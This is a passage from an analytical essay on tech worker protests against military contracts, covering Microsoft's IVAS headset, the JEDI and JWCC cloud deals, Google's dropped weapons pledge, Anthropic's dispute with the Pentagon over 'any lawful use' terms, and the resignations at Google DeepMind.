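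The post on Opinio Juris further objects to the word "withhold", arguing that the Army wanted Microsoft to develop something new, not hand over something it already had. This is largely right, although HoloLens itself was an existing product. The post also argues that scientists must think about how a government might use their work even when that government is democratic. It cites napalm and the atomic bomb, both of which the United States developed and used as a democracy. It does not put IVAS in the same class, and it allows that Microsoft might have concluded, after careful thought, that the benefits outweighed the harm. But it criticizes Nadella for offering democracy as a substitute for that thought.

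The argument from democratic control is even weaker when applied to an individual employee. Democratic control helps determine who may decide on war and weapons, but a person can accept that decision and still decline to carry it out. The United States excused conscientious objectors from combat when it drafted soldiers, and a software engineer has a far weaker obligation to the Army than a conscript. The argument also has little force for employees who are not American. The employees called themselves a "global coalition" and objected to helping "one country's government". Many people in such a group could not vote for the institutions that Nadella said "we have elected".

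His defense therefore works better against the letter's demands than against the employees' refusal to do weapons work. They wanted Microsoft to stop all such work, not just excuse them from it, which would have bound colleagues who were happy to do it. To justify that, they needed to show that the work was wrong, or at least that Microsoft had misled the people who built HoloLens. In the letter, they make a reasonable case that Microsoft misled those people but mostly assume that the work was wrong.

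The Army's reply addressed whether the work was wrong by appealing to deterrence, which the employees had not discussed. A spokesman, Lt. Col. Isaac Taylor, told Task & Purpose that keeping an advantage over adversaries and deterring aggression "is the safest way to preserve peace". If he was right, a more lethal headset could save lives without anyone using it in battle.

### IVAS after the letter

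Microsoft kept the contract, and in March 2021 the Army expanded it with a production agreement worth up to $22 billion, under which Microsoft was to make headsets for more than 120,000 soldiers.

In 2022, the Pentagon's testing office ran soldiers through training scenarios and found that they hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, with the IVAS 1.0 headset than with their existing equipment. Soldiers reported disorientation, headaches, motion sickness, and eye and neck strain, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*. The same year, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the program had never defined how much user acceptance would count as success. The auditors warned that the Army risked spending nearly $22 billion on "a system that soldiers may not want to use".

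Microsoft produced nearly 10,000 version 1.0 and 1.1 headsets, and almost all of them are going into storage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, put the cost of the program at $1.8 billion. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) concluded that three successive efforts since 2018 had yet to deliver a capability soldiers could use in operations.

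The Army and GAO disagree about the headset's last version, 1.2. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that version 1.2 had fixed the reliability and low-light problems well enough but cost too much to mass-produce. Seck (2026) reported in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* that GAO found it had not adequately dealt with soldiers' complaints about low light and the weight on their helmets. In August 2025, soldiers told Task & Purpose that they were wearing IVAS headsets on patrol with border agents at the US–Mexico border. The 2019 letter had not raised that use, though in 2018 Microsoft employees had petitioned against the company's work for immigration authorities.

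None of these accounts links the failure to the protest. GAO blamed the decision to start production with little testing in realistic conditions, and the failure to act on soldiers' reports. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general, told a House hearing in June 2026 that fast-moving requirements had pushed the program into "immature technologies". The letter is also unlikely to have contributed because the Army signed the far larger agreement two years later, and Microsoft went on to build thousands of headsets. The employees had feared the device would make soldiers deadlier, but in the 2022 tests it made them less deadly. Those results don't answer the employees' objection to Microsoft's intent, but they do mean that soldiers' complaints did far more than the letter to stop IVAS.

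*Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025) reports that by May 2025 Microsoft had handed the contract to Anduril, a defense technology company, which was working on military headsets with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The transfer partly resolved the HoloLens engineers' objection about consent, since people who join Anduril know that they will be making military equipment. Meta's engineers, however, are in much the same position as the HoloLens team was in 2018.

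The Army has since started again with a program called Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril announced a $159 million award for prototypes in September 2025, and the Army also chose Rivet, a startup in Washington, D.C. The Army is using about 400 of Microsoft's version 1.2 headsets as stand-ins while the new designs are developed. Members of the House Armed Services Committee want GAO to examine the new program so that it avoids the mistakes of IVAS, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army’s SBMC Program*.

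Anduril's own headset, EagleEye, resembles IVAS but moves the battery to the soldier's chest plate to take weight off the head. Rivet is making smart glasses instead and had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026, according to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026). Its chief executive, Dave Marra, wants soldiers to use the glasses to command AI agents, which would command robots and drones.

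## Military contracts and worker protest from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft won the JEDI contract in October 2019, a year after some of its employees asked it not to bid. The Pentagon canceled it less than two years later. The documented causes were delay and a legal fight between companies that all wanted the work.

### Amazon's lawsuit and the end of JEDI

Amazon, the early favorite, sued after losing the contract to Microsoft. *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft* (Nix and Capaccio, 2021) reports that Amazon accused the Pentagon of ignoring its superior technology and overlooking Microsoft's "key failures" to meet the requirements. Amazon blamed President Trump, who it said regarded Jeff Bezos as his "political enemy". It cited a book by Guy Snodgrass, a former speechwriter for Defense Secretary Mattis. According to Snodgrass, Trump wanted Mattis to "screw Amazon" by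 keeping the company from bidding, but Mattis did not comply. The Pentagon denied that politics had influenced the award. Its inspector general found no evidence of interference by Trump, but White House officials had restricted the investigation.

Early in 2021, Pentagon officials said they might abandon JEDI if the court declined to dismiss Amazon's claims about Trump. The judge let the case continue in April, and the Pentagon canceled the contract on July 6. In a press release quoted in PilieroMazza's *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract, Takes New Direction on Cloud Procurement*, the Pentagon cited "evolving requirements, increased cloud conversancy, and industry advances". John Sherman, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said that the decision was "really about mission need" and that the prospect of endless litigation was not the main reason.

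Sherman's explanation is partly tied to the lawsuit. The requirements went out of date because the contract was delayed, and *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022) attributes the delays to Amazon's legal challenge. The officials' earlier warning also suggests that the lawsuit mattered more than Sherman allowed. Oracle had brought its own suit, alleging that Amazon offered jobs to two Pentagon employees while they were working on the contract. Oracle lost an appeal in September 2020.

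The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which several companies would share. At first the Pentagon considered only Amazon and Microsoft capable of the work, but Sherman promised to approach Google, IBM and Oracle too. By November 2021 it had invited Google and Oracle to compete alongside Amazon and Microsoft, according to GovConWire's *DOD Invites 4 Companies to Bid on Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability Contract* (2021). In December 2022 all four won a share of the contract, which was worth $9 billion and was due to run until June 2028.

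JWCC dropped the single-supplier rule that Google had complained about in 2018, but the work was just as military. The new cloud was to carry unclassified, secret and top-secret data to personnel around the world. It would also support joint all-domain command and control, an effort to connect the sensors and commanders of all the military services, according to the Air Force Sustainment Center's *DOD Aims for New Enterprise-Wide Cloud by 2022*. Four years after telling the press that it could not be sure JEDI would fit its AI Principles, Google was helping to supply the computing for combat operations, though those principles still ruled out AI for weapons.

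### The weapons pledge and the drone contest

Google removed that pledge on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. Alex Turner, then a research scientist there, describes the change in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The 2018 principles had also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The new ones replaced both prohibitions with a judgment about whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. The wording did change, but Hassabis later told employees that the principles had not. Turner answers that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can talk themselves out of it later.

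Google could still turn down military work. On February 11, 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, based on records its reporters reviewed, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Turner, usually a harsh critic of Google, concedes that this review has "teeth that bite, at least sometimes". There is no sign of a public employee campaign against the drone project, so the withdrawal is better evidence of the influence of internal review than of protest.

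The drone proposal was also an easy case to review because it made clear what the drones were for. A general-purpose AI model on a classified network has no single use for reviewers to judge, and the military won't tell Google each time it uses the model to help choose a target. Microsoft employees had made much the same complaint about JEDI.

### Anthropic's refusal and the two worker statements

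In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its model, Claude, went into use on classified systems. The Pentagon made similar deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Reason. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept terms allowing "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits in its contract, which barred Claude from carrying out mass surveillance of Americans and from controlling weapons that kill without human oversight. Defense officials threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the technology, and set a deadline of February 27.

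Groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published their first joint statement that day. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026) reproduces it along with a second statement from March 30. In the February statement, the groups demanded that executives at the three companies "reject the Pentagon's advances" and tell workers about contracts with immigration and border agencies. They also asked Congress to ban the use of AI for unconstitutional violence and surveillance. The signers included the Communications Workers of America, the Alphabet Workers Union and two campaigns against tech contracts with Israel (No Tech for Apartheid and No Azure for Apartheid), but not TWC.

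TWC and five other organizations signed the March 30 statement. Congress was preparing to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and the signers wanted lawmakers to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data from brokers without a warrant and to ban AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. They called on tech leaders and fellow workers to press Congress for both.

The March demands are narrower than those of TWC's 2018 petition, which told four companies to stay out of war altogether. The March signers said they would not stand for the use of their labor "for war", but they asked no company to refuse a contract. This approach suits the new terms, because when a contract permits any lawful use, a company can no longer restrict the military by objecting to a particular project, but Congress can by changing the law. For example, legal experts say that agencies can now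 lawfully buy data from brokers and could use AI to assemble it into detailed profiles.

The record gives no basis for crediting TWC with the February statement, though its absence does not show that it disagreed, and its members may have taken part through other groups. Its other documented work in 2026 was closer to labor organizing and education. A TWC member told the San Francisco Examiner that early union drives were under way at several large tech companies in the city (Lansing, 2026, *How to Seize the Means of Tech Production*). In October the group co-organized a free talk by JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine about their book (Travaglini, 2026, *Debugging a private free-for-all*).

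Anthropic held to its limits, and the Pentagon carried out its threat to label the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in Northern California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. The ruling supports restrictions on Claude both within the military and in contractors' work for it, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further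 review. As far as is known, the courts were still split in early December 2026.

### Google's agreement and the reaction of its staff

Google signed its own classified agreement in late April 2026, allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that under the agreement the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told her that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful government use. He thought OpenAI's contract was stricter, though OpenAI had published only a small part of it.

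Before Google signed the deal, nearly 600 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai opposing it. The total later reached about 1,000, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously. That was still far fewer than signed the Maven letter. The researcher said Google never clearly told employees about the agreement and that many had not heard of it, which would have held down the number of signatures. Management replied in a memo to staff that Google "proudly" works with the military and would continue to.

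Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He concluded that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it could not replace. In late February he organized a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and a review body that could report to the whole company when management overruled it. Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff, but they had not evaluated it when Google signed the deal, and Turner then left.

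In June, René Mayrhofer, Google's director of Android platform security, also resigned. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) quotes his farewell note, which called his departure "unavoidable." He also criticized the company for abandoning its climate goals. Two DeepMind employees left in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC investigation, reports that Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, said Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI. Google told the BBC that it reviews its public-sector contracts under consistent procedures, including its AI Principles.

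Sofia Liguori, the other employee, had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on making electricity grids more efficient. In Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she says she objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well as the Pentagon. She stopped working the day after the April agreement became public, used sick leave and vacation, and formally resigned on October 20. Dean had also left by early August, but Turner notes that nothing public connects his departure to the deal.

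Google kept the agreement but made a smaller concession in November, when an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce a contract clause barring them from criticizing it after they left. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Liguori with helping to bring this about by speaking out despite the clause.

### Why workers have less leverage

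Tan and Redwine date the decline to about 2022. In an interview titled *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc 2026), Tan says workers used to have bargaining power because they could easily find another job. Higher interest rates then made companies less willing to spend on salaries and perks, and layoffs followed. Redwine says organizing fell to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, before concern about AI revived it. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told *Fortune* that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees.

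The layoffs explanation is convincing for ordinary engineers, who now risk more by quitting, but not for leading AI researchers. In June 2026, John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left DeepMind for Anthropic. Days earlier, Noam Shazeer had announced a move to OpenAI, although Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him back with part of his company's team. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes intensifying competition for top talent. People in such demand could still threaten a company, so layoffs cannot explain why Google signed the agreement. Turner suspects that Dean never made the threat, but his only evidence is the agreement's lack of binding terms.

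The timing of Google's military work doesn't fit this explanation very well either. Google was already pursuing JWCC in 2021, before the layoffs, when engineers still had the bargaining power that Tan describes. The later downturn probably made objections easier for management to ignore.

Tan also argues that strikes do little immediate damage in tech because so many employees build future products. When technical staff at The New York Times struck on the day of the 2024 presidential election, nothing major broke. Tan's argument gives good reason to doubt that a strike would have stopped the Pentagon agreement. But it applied equally to software engineers in 2018, so it can't explain a loss of leverage since then.

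Laura Nolan says organizing inside Google has become harder because the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Liguori says moderators deleted news articles she had posted about the Israeli contract if they contained the word "genocide". Yet Turner criticized the Pentagon's terms in a DeepMind discussion channel, received more than 125 heart reactions and privately asked the colleagues who left them to sign his petition. A determined organizer can still reach a few hundred people, though not easily the whole company. The restrictions help explain why the April letter drew fewer signers than the one in 2018, but not why management rejected it.

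Companies have also dismissed protesters. Google fired 50 workers in 2024, and Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed after they organized a campus vigil for Palestinians that October. Lazare's *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* also describes a Cisco employee who lost his job after confronting the chief executive on stage. These cases concerned Israel, but they would give workers reason to hesitate before publicly protesting against the Pentagon. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation, which the company says its policies forbid.

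Protest has still had some effect despite the dismissals. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after journalists revealed that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. No Azure for Apartheid, which Nasr had helped start, had been campaigning against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military for more than a year. The group claimed a victory but pointed out that most of that work continued. The press investigation was probably decisive, since it provided evidence of a specific misuse that Microsoft could act on. Employees are unlikely to get similar evidence about a classified American network.

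The biggest change since 2018 is that a company risks more by refusing the Pentagon. Defense officials harshly criticized Google when it gave up Maven, but it could still compete for other contracts. By May 2026, eight companies had classified AI agreements with the Pentagon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), and Anthropic had become an example of what could happen to a company that held out. Google's management can now say that everyone else accepts these terms and that rejecting them would be dangerous. Only the second argument is new, because Amazon and Microsoft were ready to take JEDI when Google withdrew.

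Even so, Google had some room to bargain. OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" terms before Google did, and faced employee dissent, a senior resignation and a customer boycott. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. If Bullock's reading is right, OpenAI also got firmer language on surveillance than Google did. Customers may have made the difference, as Jessa Lingel had suggested in 2018 that they would, since Google's employees had no comparable boycott behind them. Google had also dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so the threat cannot be the only reason Google changed direction.

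Tan and Redwine explain the change politically. They argue that executives moved toward Trump partly because their own employees had rebelled, and used layoffs to restore control. Tan said at the Engelberg Center's *Book Event* that the book tells this history "through the lens of class struggle". That perspective may lead them to overstate the role of worker unrest in decisions that companies also had commercial reasons to make. Hassabis gives a different reason for military work, that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner replies that Google could supply acceptable uses and refuse the rest. Anthropic tried roughly that and lost its contract, so the option was less available than Turner suggests.

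The Pentagon's defenders see a supplier's ability to refuse as a weakness. Eastman (2026) argues in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the military need not depend on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The same reasoning applies to a company whose employees might force it to withdraw. The New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of Maven. They grew more worried when several of Google's leading researchers, including Dean, signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Commanders have good reason to worry about losing a system mid-operation, but Google let the Maven contract run to its end, which left the military time to find a replacement.
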